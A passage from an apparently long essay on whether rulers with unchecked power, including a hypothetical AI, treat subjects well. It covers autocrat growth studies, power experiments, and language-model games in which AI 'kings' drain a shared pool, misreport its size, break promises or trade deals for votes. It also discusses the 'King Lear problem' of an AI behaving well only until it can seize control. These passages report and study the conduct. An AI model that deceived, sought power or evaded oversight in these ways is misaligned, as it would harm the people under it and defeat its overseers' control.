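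Lee's policies outlasted him in office because a party and a civil service had reasons to continue them. Joseph's policies depended much more on Joseph himself. He probably wanted to improve his subjects' lives, but he had persuaded few of the people who would have to carry out his orders after his death.

### Counting autocrats by growth

Rizio and Skali looked for successful autocrats in data from 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. They counted a leader as an autocrat if the country scored below 6 on Polity, a scale of political institutions that runs from −10 to 10. For each of 661 autocrats, they compared economic growth during the leader's time in office with the average for all countries and years, and deliberately credited the leader with the whole difference.

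Even if leaders had no effect on growth, Rizio and Skali's test should by chance find unusually high growth under about 2.5 percent of the 661 autocrats, or 16 or 17 of them, and unusually low growth under about as many. It found unusually high growth under 3.3 percent, or about 22, which is not significantly more than chance would produce. It found unusually low growth under 6.8 percent, or about 45, which is significantly more.

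The pattern changed little when the analysis covered only autocrats who had lasted more than ten years, left out each leader's first or last two years, or adjusted for commodity prices. Spending on health and education measures welfare a little more directly than growth does. High spenders were again no more common than chance predicts, but autocrats who spent unusually little on education were more common than that. No autocrat was significantly better than average at avoiding recessions of more than 2 percent. This is weaker evidence against autocrats than it seems, because most years have no such recession, so even a perfect record barely stands out.

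Conditions in the autocrats' countries, such as war or geography, may also explain both the shortage of successes and the surplus of failures. Growth averaged about 0.8 percentage points lower under autocrats. If such conditions reduced growth under all of them, more would fall into the bottom group and fewer would reach the top one, even if the autocrats themselves had no effect.

To deal with this, Rizio and Skali compared growth in the same countries just before and just after these leaders took office. Growth fell after the bad autocrats arrived but did not rise significantly after the good ones did, so they concluded that successful autocrats had mostly benefited from growth that was already under way. That conclusion seems too strong, because their estimates for the good autocrats ranged from about 3 to 6 points of extra growth, which would be an enormous effect, with margins of error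 too wide to rule out zero. The fall under the bad autocrats is not very surprising, since Rizio and Skali had picked these leaders for low growth in office.

Rizio and Skali can't tell a kind autocrat from a selfish one who found growth useful, so they treat their count as an upper limit on benevolence. It is an upper limit only on benevolence that raised growth, because it leaves out rulers who cared about their people but managed the economy badly, and rulers who accepted slower growth for the sake of clean air or shorter working hours.

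### Deaths in office

A slump may bring a leader down, which makes it hard to tell whether leaders affect growth. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) got around this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident, such as Samora Machel of Mozambique, who died in a plane crash in 1986. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so if growth changes more than usual afterwards, the change of leader is a likely cause.

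Jones and Olken's "Do Leaders Matter?" (2005) found that economic growth changed after the deaths of autocrats, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, but not after the deaths of democratic leaders. It estimated that replacing a leader with one who was better by one standard deviation, a typical difference between leaders, would raise growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. This is the best-known evidence that individual autocrats affect growth, but it doesn't show whether they usually help or harm it.

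The finding is also fragile. Easterly and Pennings report that when Johnson and colleagues re-ran the analysis in 2013 with a newer version of the same income data, the result reversed, so that the deaths of democrats affected growth and those of autocrats did not. Easterly's *Benevolent Autocrats* (2011) adds that the effects faded. About 65 percent of a country's departure from world average growth in the five years after a death disappeared in the next five. An effect that fades so fast could not explain much of Singapore's growth under Lee, which exceeded the world average by 3 or 4 percentage points a year for decades.

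### Why leaders get too much credit

Easterly thinks that much of the belief in benevolent autocrats comes from confusing the probability that a fast-growing country is an autocracy with the probability that an autocracy grows fast. Among developing countries between 1960 and 2008, he counted ten big successes, whose income per person grew by more than 4 percent a year. Nine of them were autocracies. But his sample included 89 autocracies, so only about one in ten was a big success, and ten others were big failures. One of the 13 democracies was also a big success, and none was a big failure.

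Successful autocracies also get more attention. The *New York Times* mentioned them in an average of about 42,000 articles each over the period, and the failed ones in fewer than 6,000 each. Some of this gap comes from China's size rather than growth, but the gap still affects which autocrats come to mind.

People also tend to credit leaders with results they didn't cause. Easterly describes an experiment in which researchers randomly picked leaders for groups that had to coordinate their choices. Group size determined how well each group did, but observers attributed the results to good or bad leadership.

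The same mistake is easy to make with growth figures because they vary so much, especially in autocracies. In one of Easterly's samples, growth varied more from year to year under the same autocrat than average growth did between autocrats. When he simulated a world in which leaders had no effect, random variation alone produced about 70 percent of the apparent spread between autocrats.

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to separate leaders' effects on growth from luck, using a method that economists use to judge schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. They treat a country's growth in any year, relative to its region, as the sum of the leader's effect, a lasting country effect and noise. In their simulations, the standard deviation was 1.5 percentage points for leaders' effects, 1 point for country effects and 5 points for noise. A leader's average growth therefore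 has to be shrunk towards zero, by an amount that depends on how long he ruled.

Suppose a leader held office for six years, during which growth averaged 3 points above normal, in a country where other leaders had ordinary results. Averaging over six years reduces the variance of the noise from 25 to about 4.2. The variance of leaders' true effects is 2.25, and country effects that we can't remove using the other leaders' records add about 0.4. We can credit the leader with 2.25 divided by the sum of all three variances, or about a third of the 3 points. The best estimate of his contribution is 1 point, with a 95 percent range from about −1.4 to 3.4, so he could easily have been bad for growth. If he had kept up the same average for thirty years, the range would only just exclude zero.

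In the simulations, assuming that all leaders were equally good gave more accurate results than judging them by average growth in office. Easterly and Pennings then applied their method to about 650 real leaders who had served for at least three years. Only about 45 had an effect on growth, positive or negative, that they could distinguish from zero. Khama had the largest significant positive effect. Raoul Cédras, a general who overthrew Haiti's elected president in 1991, had the largest negative one, though much of the damage came from the foreign sanctions that followed.

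These results conflict with those of Rizio and Skali, who think bad autocrats stand out clearly. Easterly and Pennings found that autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to stand out. The journal version, *Leader value added* (2025), puts it slightly more cautiously, as "not much more likely". The conflict comes largely from method. Rizio and Skali attribute all of a country's poor growth under an autocrat to him, while Easterly and Pennings first consider how the country did under other leaders and how noisy its figures are. Their approach is fairer to individual rulers, but it is so cautious that it would miss many real effects, good and bad.

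Both pairs of researchers agree that autocrats who are good for growth are hard to find. Growth under autocrats may also be lower than official statistics show. Easterly and Pennings cite a study that used satellite images of night-time lights and concluded that autocracies overstate their growth.

### Autocrats with and without a party behind them

The studies so far put Lee's Singapore and Mobutu's Zaire in the same category, but a forecast about unchecked power depends more on whether anyone could restrain the autocrat. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) separates institutionalized autocracies from personalist ones, where the ruler faces few constraints. Across 176 countries from 1961 to 2010, annual growth averaged 2.4 percent in democracies, 2.31 percent in institutionalized autocracies and 1.37 percent in personalist autocracies. An extra percentage point of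 growth a year for fifty years makes a country 64 percent richer.

Countries with personalist rulers may differ from others in many ways, so Blattman and colleagues, in a 2026 revision, also compared each country with itself at other times, estimating how its income changed when it moved from one type of government to another. They adjusted for shocks that hit all countries in the same year and, because regime changes often follow a slump, for the country's income in each of the previous four years.

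Institutionalized autocracies did not differ significantly from democracies in any of the seven main estimates. In three of the seven, personalist rule reduced income significantly compared with institutionalized autocracy, by between 0.86 and 1.10 percent in the first year. A fourth estimate was negative but not significant, and the other three were just above zero.

That is a mixed result, and two of the three significant estimates rely on the same measure of personal power. The several available measures often disagree about which regimes are personalist, and even about whether Mao's was. Blattman and colleagues therefore claim only that where the data show that autocracy harms growth, the harm is concentrated in personalist regimes.

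This claim holds under many changes to the analysis, including dropping any one country, leaving out planned economies and allowing for how long the leader had ruled. The regime's harshness doesn't seem to explain it either. The Soviet Union after Stalin was a strict dictatorship with a fairly institutionalized leadership, while Venezuela under Hugo Chávez held elections but concentrated power in one man. The choice of income data matters more. With other data, one further measure usually shows a significant penalty, but another sometimes shows personalist autocracies doing better than institutionalized ones.

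The reasons for the penalty also depend on how personalist rule is measured. When Blattman and colleagues measured how far the ruler had consolidated power, personalist regimes had less private investment, lower productivity and more riots. Riots occurred in about a quarter of all country-years, and personalist rule made them about 9 percentage points more likely. When the researchers instead counted the institutions that could veto the ruler's policies, personalist regimes had fewer children in school, more child deaths and more civil war. These outcomes are better measures of a ruler's kindness than growth is, and they fit selectorate theory's prediction that a ruler with a narrow base of support will neglect public goods.

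Singapore under Lee's party and China after Mao count as fairly institutionalized here, so the most famous benevolent autocrats are weak evidence of what a ruler does when nobody can stop him.

### A gamble on one mind

Hereditary monarchy gives a clearer test of how much a single ruler's judgement matters, because kings inherited their thrones regardless of ability. Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, studied 331 European monarchs who reigned between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. They started with the grades that the American scholar Frederick Adams Woods gave to monarchs' abilities and their states' success in the early twentieth century. Monarchs he graded as abler had more successful states, but that alone proves little, because a historian who knows that a kingdom prospered may assume that its king was able.

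The researchers used inbreeding as a source of chance differences in rulers' ability. Royal families had married their relatives for centuries, and children of closely related parents tend to have lower cognitive ability. Charles II of Spain was about as inbred as the child of a brother and sister, was ill all his life and died childless in 1700, which set off a European war. Nobody had planned how inbred each heir would be, and relationships from many generations back added to it, often without the family's knowledge.

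Monarchs who were more inbred had lower ability, and their states did worse. The result also holds when states are measured by territory gained or lost, which depends less on Woods's opinions. Inbred kings were probably sicklier and less likely to leave an heir, so some of the damage may have come from disputed successions rather than poor decisions. Success in this study means the success of the state, so a king who conquered his neighbours scored well however the neighbours fared.

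Ottinger and Voigtländer found that where a parliament constrained the monarch, the monarch's ability made no difference to how well the state did. Any king, foolish or brilliant, had to get his plans past other people. Without such a parliament, the state's performance depended on the ability of whoever happened to be born first.

This makes unchecked rule a gamble on one person's mind. Some people would accept the gamble for the chance of a Lee Kuan Yew, but they should want higher average growth in exchange for the risk. In the modern figures, growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, and personalist autocracies have the lowest average. Easterly warns that much of the extra variation comes from other features of these countries, such as poverty, civil war and dependence on a few exports. Even so, nothing in the data suggests that removing the checks on a ruler raises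 average growth.

The losses can also be harder to reverse than the gains. A good king can refill a treasury that a bad one emptied, but he can't bring back people who starved. An AI that ruled alone would be the same kind of gamble, because people would depend on the motives and judgment of one mind.

### Long reigns

A ruler who begins well may not continue to rule well. In *The Dictator Effect*, Papaioannou and van Zanden (2015) found that longer tenures among dictators went with slower growth, higher inflation and weaker institutions. The finding is more persuasive because bad growth tends to push leaders out, so those who survive for decades should, if anything, look better than average.

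Blattman and colleagues mention two ways this could happen, although they don't test either. People who fear a ruler stop telling him bad news, and a ruler who fears a coup prefers loyal assistants to able ones. Both problems would tend to grow as he replaced the colleagues who had known him before he was powerful.

But part of the decline may be an illusion. Easterly found that unusually fast growth tends to fall back towards the average under autocrats and democrats alike. A dictator who came to power at the start of a boom would therefore seem to get worse with time even if he governed the same way throughout. The earlier finding that leaders provide fewer public goods over their reigns was also weak. Long rule probably makes autocrats worse on average, but not always, as Lee's 31 years show.

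### Who comes next

Every human autocrat eventually dies, and what he has built may then depend on his successor. The Roman emperors of the second century are a well-known example. From Nerva to Antoninus Pius, four successive emperors had no surviving son and adopted a grown man as heir, and historians have generally admired the results. Marcus Aurelius, the last of the adopted heirs, had a son, Commodus, who came to sole power at 18, executed senators and performed as a gladiator. Conspirators had Commodus strangled in 192, and civil war followed.

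Choosing an able adult as heir can endanger the ruler, because an heir with talent and followers has the means and a motive to take over early. Without an heir, though, the ruler's supporters have little reason to stay loyal as he ages, since nobody will be there to reward them after he dies. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, argue that inheritance by the eldest son eased this problem, because a child had time to wait. Among 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, they found that rivals deposed fewer kings where the eldest son inherited. But this rule also left the next ruler's ability to chance.

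A ruling party can choose its leaders more carefully. In Mexico, the Institutional Revolutionary Party governed for most of the twentieth century, and each president served a single six-year term. A party that can replace its leader without losing power can also get rid of a bad one. Rizio and Skali describe a model by Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu in which autocracy produces good growth because the people around the leader could stay in power without him, so he performs well.

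So autocracies are most likely to keep governing well when the autocrat's power is in fact limited. But those limits can disappear too. China's 1982 constitution, adopted while Deng was in charge, limited the president to two terms, and in 2018 the legislature removed that limit for Xi Jinping.

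## Does power make its holder treat others worse?

Rulers who escape the limits on their power often govern badly, but it is hard to tell from history whether power made them worse. In 1887 the historian Lord Acton made the best-known claim that it does: "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." He was criticising another historian, Mandell Creighton, for judging the Renaissance popes too gently. If Acton was right, even a humanlike AI with good motives might become a bad ruler once nobody could stop it.

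### Three explanations for bad rulers

Acton's explanation is that power corrupts people. A decent person takes office, hears mostly flattery, loses the habit of imagining how others feel, and comes to think he deserves more than they do.

Rulers could be just as bad even if power changed nobody, because of who becomes a ruler. People who enjoy dominating others may be keener to seek power, and ruthless people may be better at winning it. Joseph Stalin helped to organise a bank robbery that killed about forty people in 1907, long before he came to power.

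Disinhibition means power frees people to act on traits they already had. A man with a violent temper may control it around his employer but lose it with his servants. If he became king, he would treat everybody as he had treated his servants, whereas a gentle man who became king would stay gentle.

These explanations can all be true of the same ruler, but they have different implications for an AI that never competed for office. If selection explains most tyrants, the history of dictators is too gloomy a guide to such an AI, because dictators are an unusual sample of humanity. Hereditary monarchs, who got their thrones by birth, would be a better comparison. Selection could still matter, because an AI that seized power would have selected itself, and because developers choose which versions of a model to keep, perhaps favouring ones that are good at winning people over.

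If rulers mistreat people mainly because power corrupts them, an AI's good conduct before it gained power would offer little protection. But some of what corrupts people may have no equivalent in a machine. A language model's parameters, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while people use it, so putting it in charge would change what it reads and what it can do, but not its parameters. An AI that kept learning while in power could change. An AI might also have learned from history books that rulers grow cruel, and act the same way.

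If power disinhibits its holder, an AI in power would act on whatever tendencies it already had. A kind AI would rule kindly, but people would need to find out whether it was kind before it gained power.

### Giving students power over each other

An experiment can rule out selection by choosing leaders at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, did this with business students in Switzerland. To improve on earlier experiments, which had often asked people only to imagine having power, they had leaders decide how much real money other people in the room would get.

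The first study had 478 participants, 162 of whom became leaders. Each leader had one or three followers and made a single anonymous choice. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders also had a fourth option, in which they gained 150 points and their followers lost 180 in total.

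Leaders with one follower and three options had a 39 percent chance of making a selfish choice. The chance was 61 percent for leaders with three followers and three options, 59 percent for those with one follower and four options, and 78 percent for those with three followers and four options.

The second study had 240 participants and lasted longer. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked participants what a responsible leader should do, and then told everyone the result: only about 3 percent had chosen the selfish option. The 168 leaders each started with one follower and made fifteen decisions, in three stages of five. In the second stage, 72 leaders picked at random got two more followers. In the third, those 72 also got a fourth option, which was very selfish.

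Among these 72, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 percent to 25 percent and then to 39 percent, while among the others it stayed between 13 and 15 percent. Many leaders also broke their own stated standards. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 81 percent of those with extra power chose it at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53 percent of the rest.

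Leaders who scored as more honest on a personality questionnaire took less at the start, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that extra power affected them less. Extra power had more than twice as large an effect on leaders with high testosterone as on those with low testosterone. The researchers measured testosterone but did not alter it, so something that goes along with it could be responsible. If testosterone does matter, this part of the human pattern would not carry over directly to an AI, which has no hormones.

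### Did the leaders change, or did the temptation?

The researchers think of a leader as weighing money against guilt. Suppose that each point he takes beyond what the group considers fair causes him as much discomfort as losing 1.2 points. He will then take only what is fair. If power numbs him and the discomfort falls to 0.8 points, he will take as much as the rules allow. This would be corruption in Acton's sense, and the researchers suspect that something like it happened.

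But the leaders may not have changed. Suppose that breaking the group's rule makes a leader feel guilt equivalent to losing 100 points, however much he takes. He would refuse to break it for 50 points but would break it for 150, so adding the fourth option would make him act selfishly without changing his character. Adding followers also changed more than the leader's power. The selfish option still took 60 points from the group, but each of three followers lost only 20, and many people find it easier to take a little from several people than a lot from one.

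The leaders who got no extra power controlled someone else's pay for fifteen rounds and became no more selfish. If merely holding power corrupted people quickly, they should have behaved worse over time too. The results therefore fit disinhibition or plain temptation at least as well as corruption. The findings on honesty complicate this, because if power only released existing traits, it should have affected honest leaders less.

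Either way, a humanlike AI that took more when it could get more would be dangerous, because a superintelligence in charge of people would have far more options than a student choosing from a list of four.

### When power is only a feeling

Many psychologists have studied the feeling of power rather than the options it brings. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools 106 results from such experiments to estimate the average effect on prosocial behaviour, such as helping, donating and cooperating. The experiments gave participants a role such as manager, asked them to recall a time when they had power, or exposed them to ideas associated with it.

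On average, assigning a role reduced prosocial behaviour by 0.10 standard deviations, recalling power by 0.03 and exposure to ideas by 0.22, but none of these effects could be distinguished from zero. Individual results ranged from large harmful effects to large helpful ones.

Whether other people could see the behaviour made a bigger difference. Powerful participants were more prosocial than others by 0.75 standard deviations when their behaviour was visible and less prosocial by 0.37 when it wasn't, though the second difference could be due to chance. Powerful people also responded well to appeals that stressed the benefits to the giver, but not to appeals to altruism. People with power may therefore be generous partly to protect their reputation, and an AI that did not care what its subjects thought of it would lack that motive.

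The finding about visibility rests on only ten results. Four of them come from two pairs of experiments, and the experiments in each pair have the same group sizes and the same percentage of women, so some participants may have been counted twice. About twenty of the 106 estimates in the tables also lie outside their confidence intervals, apparently because someone entered the wrong plus or minus sign. If the intervals are right, the effects of power look more benign than Zhu and colleagues report.

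The meta-analysis can be reconciled with the Swiss experiments if power harms others mostly by giving its holder new opportunities. The fourth option gave leaders a new way to enrich themselves, but remembering being captain of a team doesn't give a student one. On this explanation, feeling powerful should do little by itself.

All of these experiments differ greatly from absolute rule. In the second Swiss study, the most selfish choice gained a leader only an extra $3 a round. A larger prize might tempt more people, but people who will take $3 from a classmate may refuse to starve him. The leaders were students of about 21 who held power for part of a morning, without flattering courtiers or dangerous rivals. If power corrupts over decades, as the history of long-serving dictators suggests, fifteen rounds of a game would not show it.

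### Bosses and kings

*Bosses and Kings*, by Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), describes another experiment, in which groups of four strangers shared a pool of money and one member had the power to take all of it. Elinor Ostrom had won a Nobel prize for showing that communities can often manage shared fisheries, forests and pastures without a ruler.

The pool held $120, and each person could take up to $30 in multiples of $3. A player's payoff was one third of what he took plus one quarter of what was left at the end:

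payoff = (amount taken) / 3 + (amount left) / 4

Taking $3 therefore gave a player $1 and reduced everyone's share of the remainder by 75 cents. He gained 25 cents overall, while the other three lost a total of $2.25. All four would earn $30 each if nobody took anything, but only $10 each if everyone took the maximum.

In one version of the game, all four chose at the same time. In another, three workers chose first, then a boss saw their choices and chose under the same $30 limit. In the third, a king chose last and could take everything that remained.

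Suppose three peasants take $12 each and leave $84. A king who takes all of it earns $28, which is $7 more than if he took nothing, and each peasant loses $21. People played only once, so a king who cared only about money had no reason to take less.

The experiment also included games with the same payoffs in which players started with their own money and chose how much to put into a common fund. Kings took much less from this fund than from the pool that the group had owned from the start. They may have felt worse about taking what others had chosen to give. If a humanlike AI shared this attitude, it might respect people's savings more than their air or oceans, which, like the pool, nobody had contributed.

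### Language models as kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapted the game for language models in a version called SovSim. Four copies of the same model play for up to twelve rounds. After each round, the money left in the pool doubles, up to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 is left, the pool collapses and the game ends.

When the game is repeated, a selfish king can earn more by taking less each round. The pool returns to $120 as long as the group leaves at least $60. If the peasants keep taking $12 each, a king who takes everything in the first round earns $28 and then nothing. A king who takes $24 a round earns $23 each time and can still take everything in the last round, for a total of $281. This makes him a stationary bandit in Olson's sense. A pool that survives is therefore not proof that the king is kind. An early collapse usually leaves the king poorer too.

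SovSim also has a version in which the king tells the peasants how much is in the pool before they choose, and may give a false figure. Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool survived all twelve rounds.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
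| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the eleven models always preserved the pool when the players were equals, but only two always did so under a king. The models were responding to their situation. Selection can't explain the difference, because the same model played every part, and corruption in the ordinary sense can't either, because nothing altered the model between roles.

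When Borah replaced the words "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels, GPT-4o still preserved the pool every time and GPT-4o-mini still emptied it at once, so the models don't seem to have been imitating the greedy kings of literature either.

Limiting how much the ruler could take made the pool last much longer. In the six models that Borah studied most closely, it lasted an average of 8.2 rounds under a boss and 4.5 under a king. The only important difference between the two roles was that the boss could take no more than $30.

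### Greed or poor planning?

Some of the kings acted selfishly but misjudged their own interests. In one run, GPT-4o-mini's king found $78 left and took $72. Its written reasoning included a correct calculation of its $25.50 payoff for that round and a description of the remaining $6 as a reasonable amount to regrow. The prompts that Borah prints omit the rule that the pool collapses below $12, ending the game, so the king may not have had that information. But even without that rule, taking $72 was a poor choice, because the remaining $6 would only have doubled to $12, while taking less could have let the pool return to $120.

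GPT-4o-mini scored 100 percent when asked directly how much an agent could take without shrinking the pool. All six models in these tests usually recognised that taking less each round would earn more over several rounds. But the models often failed to use this knowledge when they played. Llama-3.3-70B's players wrote about sustainability in the first round, yet their king took $60 and left only $15. In the next round the pool held $30, and the peasants took $27.

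GPT-5 failed for a different reason. Its pool survived every run among equals and under a boss, but lasted an average of 3.8 rounds under a king. Borah mainly blames the peasants, who reasoned that the king could take whatever they left and so took as much as they could first. They exceeded their sustainable share in 64 percent of their turns, compared with 8 percent as workers under a boss. Their fear was reasonable, since the king exceeded its own share in 70 percent of its turns. A ruler's power to take everything can therefore ruin a country partly because people expect the ruler to use it.

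GPT-4o's perfect survival rate is better evidence of planning than of kindness, because its king behaved as an intelligent stationary bandit would, although it looked the most public-spirited. In one run it took nothing in the first round, with the stated aim of encouraging sustainable behaviour. It usually took modest amounts until the final round, when it took about $75, noting in its reasoning that the pool no longer needed to regrow. The peasants also switched to maximising their own payoffs in that round.

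Kings who could misreport the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds across the six main models, usually by announcing too low a figure. However, they were told in the prompt that the figure need not be true and were asked to explain their strategy, which comes close to inviting a bluff. Misreporting made the division of money less equal, but it didn't clearly make the pool collapse sooner.

Five runs per condition is very few, and each run changes a model's survival rate by 20 points. GPT-5's fall from 100 to 0 is too large and consistent to be chance, but GPT-4o's fall from 100 to 60 could be. The main runs also used a setting that makes a model's answers nearly deterministic, so five runs provide less independent evidence than five groups of people would. When Borah allowed more randomness, GPT-4o dropped from five survivals in five runs to four. All of these models are older than today's strongest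 ones, which may plan much better. A better planner would probably avoid GPT-4o-mini's mistake, but it would not necessarily treat the peasants more kindly.

### Managers and elections

In SovSim the king's role is fixed. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, August 2026) lets language models compete for power as well as use it. In its game, five players receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common fund. The game multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token returns only 0.32 to the player who gave it. A manager can fine or reward the others. In most versions, the players elect a manager every five rounds, after speeches and private messages.

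A model's behavior as an ordinary player didn't predict how well it would manage. In games without a manager or communication, Grok 3 contributed in only 16 percent of its turns, but groups it managed earned nearly as much as those under Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best manager. GPT-4o almost always contributed as a player but was one of the weaker managers because it rarely used its powers. So a model that played selfishly could still be a useful manager, at least when it shared in the group's earnings.

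The game also gives some evidence about selection. When the manager's job had no salary, only Claude and Qwen Plus regularly offered private deals in exchange for votes. With a salary of five tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began to do so too, and Qwen Plus did so more than twice as often. GPT-4o made no such offers with or without the salary. A good salary can lead models to campaign for an office they otherwise wouldn't seek, so we can't assume that an AI will never seek power just because it hasn't yet.

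Elected managers were hard to remove. Groups made up of copies of one model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in only 4 of 48. This resembles the entrenchment of human rulers, but it is weak evidence of abuse because the opposition often split its votes between several candidates and the incumbent could vote for itself. Where all the candidates were copies of the same model, voters also had little reason to expect a new manager to do better.

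Hiding who had imposed a fine made some models less honest about how much they would contribute. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok went from breaking no promises to breaking between 2 and 4 percent of them. DeepSeek stayed honest, and Qwen broke about a fifth of its promises whether or not fines were anonymous. Seyedin and colleagues ran each setup only five times and give no margins of error, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Larger differences, such as the spread of deals for votes, are harder to attribute to chance. These models are also behind the current ones.

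### Authoritarian opinions

In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) tested 17 AI models for authoritarian attitudes, which they define as support for harming people when an authority approves, submission to authority, and strong attachment to traditional norms. They used 15 questionnaires designed for people, a set of imagined situations, and 1,000 realistic requests to write about political issues.

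All the models agreed with a substantial share of the authoritarian statements in the questionnaires, but they expressed such views in only about 1 to 8 percent of their responses to realistic writing tasks. A model's multiple-choice answers had almost no correlation with what it wrote in those tasks, while answers in its own words predicted its writing somewhat better. If a model's stated opinions barely predict its essays, we can learn very little from them about how it would govern.

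The benchmark may be better evidence about a human dictator's tools than about an AI dictator. A person who scores high on these questionnaires wants to obey a strong leader, which is different from wanting to be one. Einwiller and colleagues also gave the 17 models a hidden instruction to promote authoritarian views, and all but Claude Haiku 4.5 and YandexGPT 5 became more authoritarian. Somebody who controlled the instructions for a widely used AI service could probably use most of these models to spread propaganda.

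### The King Lear problem

In Shakespeare's *King Lear*, an old king divides his realm between his daughters according to how much they say they love him. Goneril and Regan flatter him and receive everything. Once he has given up his power, they take away his knights and leave him outside in a storm.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about catastrophic risks from AI, calls a similar difficulty with AI systems the "King Lear problem". People can observe how an AI behaves while they can retrain it or switch it off, but they want to know how it would behave if they couldn't. An AI that wanted power and understood its position would have good reason to act helpfully until it had a real chance to take control.

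Ordinary safety training may not prevent an AI from treating people worse once it has power. When developers catch an AI misbehaving, they train it to stop. The AI might learn not to misbehave, or it might learn to avoid getting caught, and known incidents would fall in both cases. Developers also can't run a decisive test, because they would have to give the AI real power over people and might be unable to take it back.

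The games with kings and managers have the same problem. Those models had unchecked power over a pool of imaginary dollars, while researchers kept complete power over the models. A model that detected a test might behave better than it would with real power, and one that identified the situation as a game might behave worse, as a gentle person may play Monopoly ruthlessly.

An AI's behavior under supervision could mislead us even if the AI isn't deceiving anyone. If power corrupts, an AI could pass every test sincerely and change later. If power only releases existing traits, some of them might stay hidden under supervision, even from the AI itself. GPT-5's players preserved the pool in every run under a boss and lost it in every run under a king, without needing to hide anything.

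Good conduct under supervision is still some evidence of how an AI would use power. The more honest Swiss students did take less at the start, and an AI that mistreated people while they could punish it would be unlikely to rule them well. Researchers could learn more if they understood a model's internal workings well enough to detect plans that its conduct concealed. Lear also disowned Cordelia, the one daughter who loved him, because she refused to flatter him. Developers could make the same mistake by choosing the AI that makes the most reassuring promises.

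## Would a ruler who feared nobody be kinder?

Some writers on AI expect a ruler whom nobody can threaten to treat subjects better. They argue that cruel rulers of the past mostly had a use for cruelty, and that a ruler with no use for it would largely give it up. In *King Lear*, however, Goneril and Regan treat their father worse once he can no longer take anything from them.

### Cruelty as a means

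Harm is instrumental when a ruler hurts people to get something else. A king tortures a suspected plotter to stay alive, and Leopold II's agents took hostages to get him rubber. Harm is non-instrumental when the ruler would want it even if he had nothing to gain and nobody to fear.

The case for optimism is that fear, scarcity and ignorance account for most of the harm rulers did to their subjects. Frightened rulers killed possible rivals. Poor ones fed their armies with grain that villages needed. Badly informed ones gave orders or believed promises that led to disaster. In 1959 the party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple its meat production in a year. His officials slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock to meet the target, production collapsed, and he killed himself.

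A ruler with a superintelligence at his command might face none of these conditions. He could also make everybody rich with one instruction, at little cost to himself, so even slight goodwill could do people a great deal of good.

### The debate between Herd and cousin_it

Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, defended this argument in a 2026 written debate with a blogger called cousin_it. Over about a month, they revised their drafts around ten times to answer each other. Both discussed a person or small group commanding an obedient superintelligence, not an AI ruling by its own motives.

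Herd goes further than the argument about means and thinks that power would gradually make most people better if they had no reason to fear losing it. In his view, character depends heavily on circumstances, and people behave worst when they feel threatened. Every ruler so far has had reason to feel threatened, if only by illness and old age, so history shows how contested power affects people. A ruler without rivals would be in nearly the opposite situation, with centuries to reflect, critics who could not hurt him, and an adviser that knew more than anyone and would tell him the truth if he asked. Herd also expects that most people would rather spend eternity as a hero than as a villain if both were equally easy.

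Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent and the chance of a very bad one at 1 to 10 percent, but stresses that he is very unsure of both. The very bad outcomes come mainly from rulers with extreme sadism or no empathy, who would not become kinder however safe they felt. Herd guesses that fewer than 1 percent of people are sadistic towards most others, but he thinks such people are more common among the powerful. If they made up 1 percent of the population and were ten times as common among those likely to win control of a superintelligence, they alone would bring the risk to 10 percent, the top of his range.

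Herd assigns almost no probability to a neglectful sovereign. He doubts that anyone would settle permanently for a superyacht and an empty galaxy, because curiosity or boredom would eventually lead them to something better. This is a guess about how a mind would develop over centuries, and nobody has observed one for that long.

On the other side, cousin_it argues that subjects have usually fared worse as the gap in power widened, as when Leopold treated the Congolese worse than the Belgians. A ruler with AI might still mistreat people whose labour he didn't need, since the early United States drove Native Americans off their land without needing their labour. Herd replies that the settlers lacked land, which a ruler with a superintelligence would not be short of.

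Even a ruler with plenty to spare might not use it to help us. As cousin_it points out, he could design creatures he liked better, or keep the people he liked and discard the rest. If he did want to help everyone, he might do it according to an ideology, for instance by putting gay people through conversion therapy or trying to create a new kind of human being, as the Soviets hoped to.

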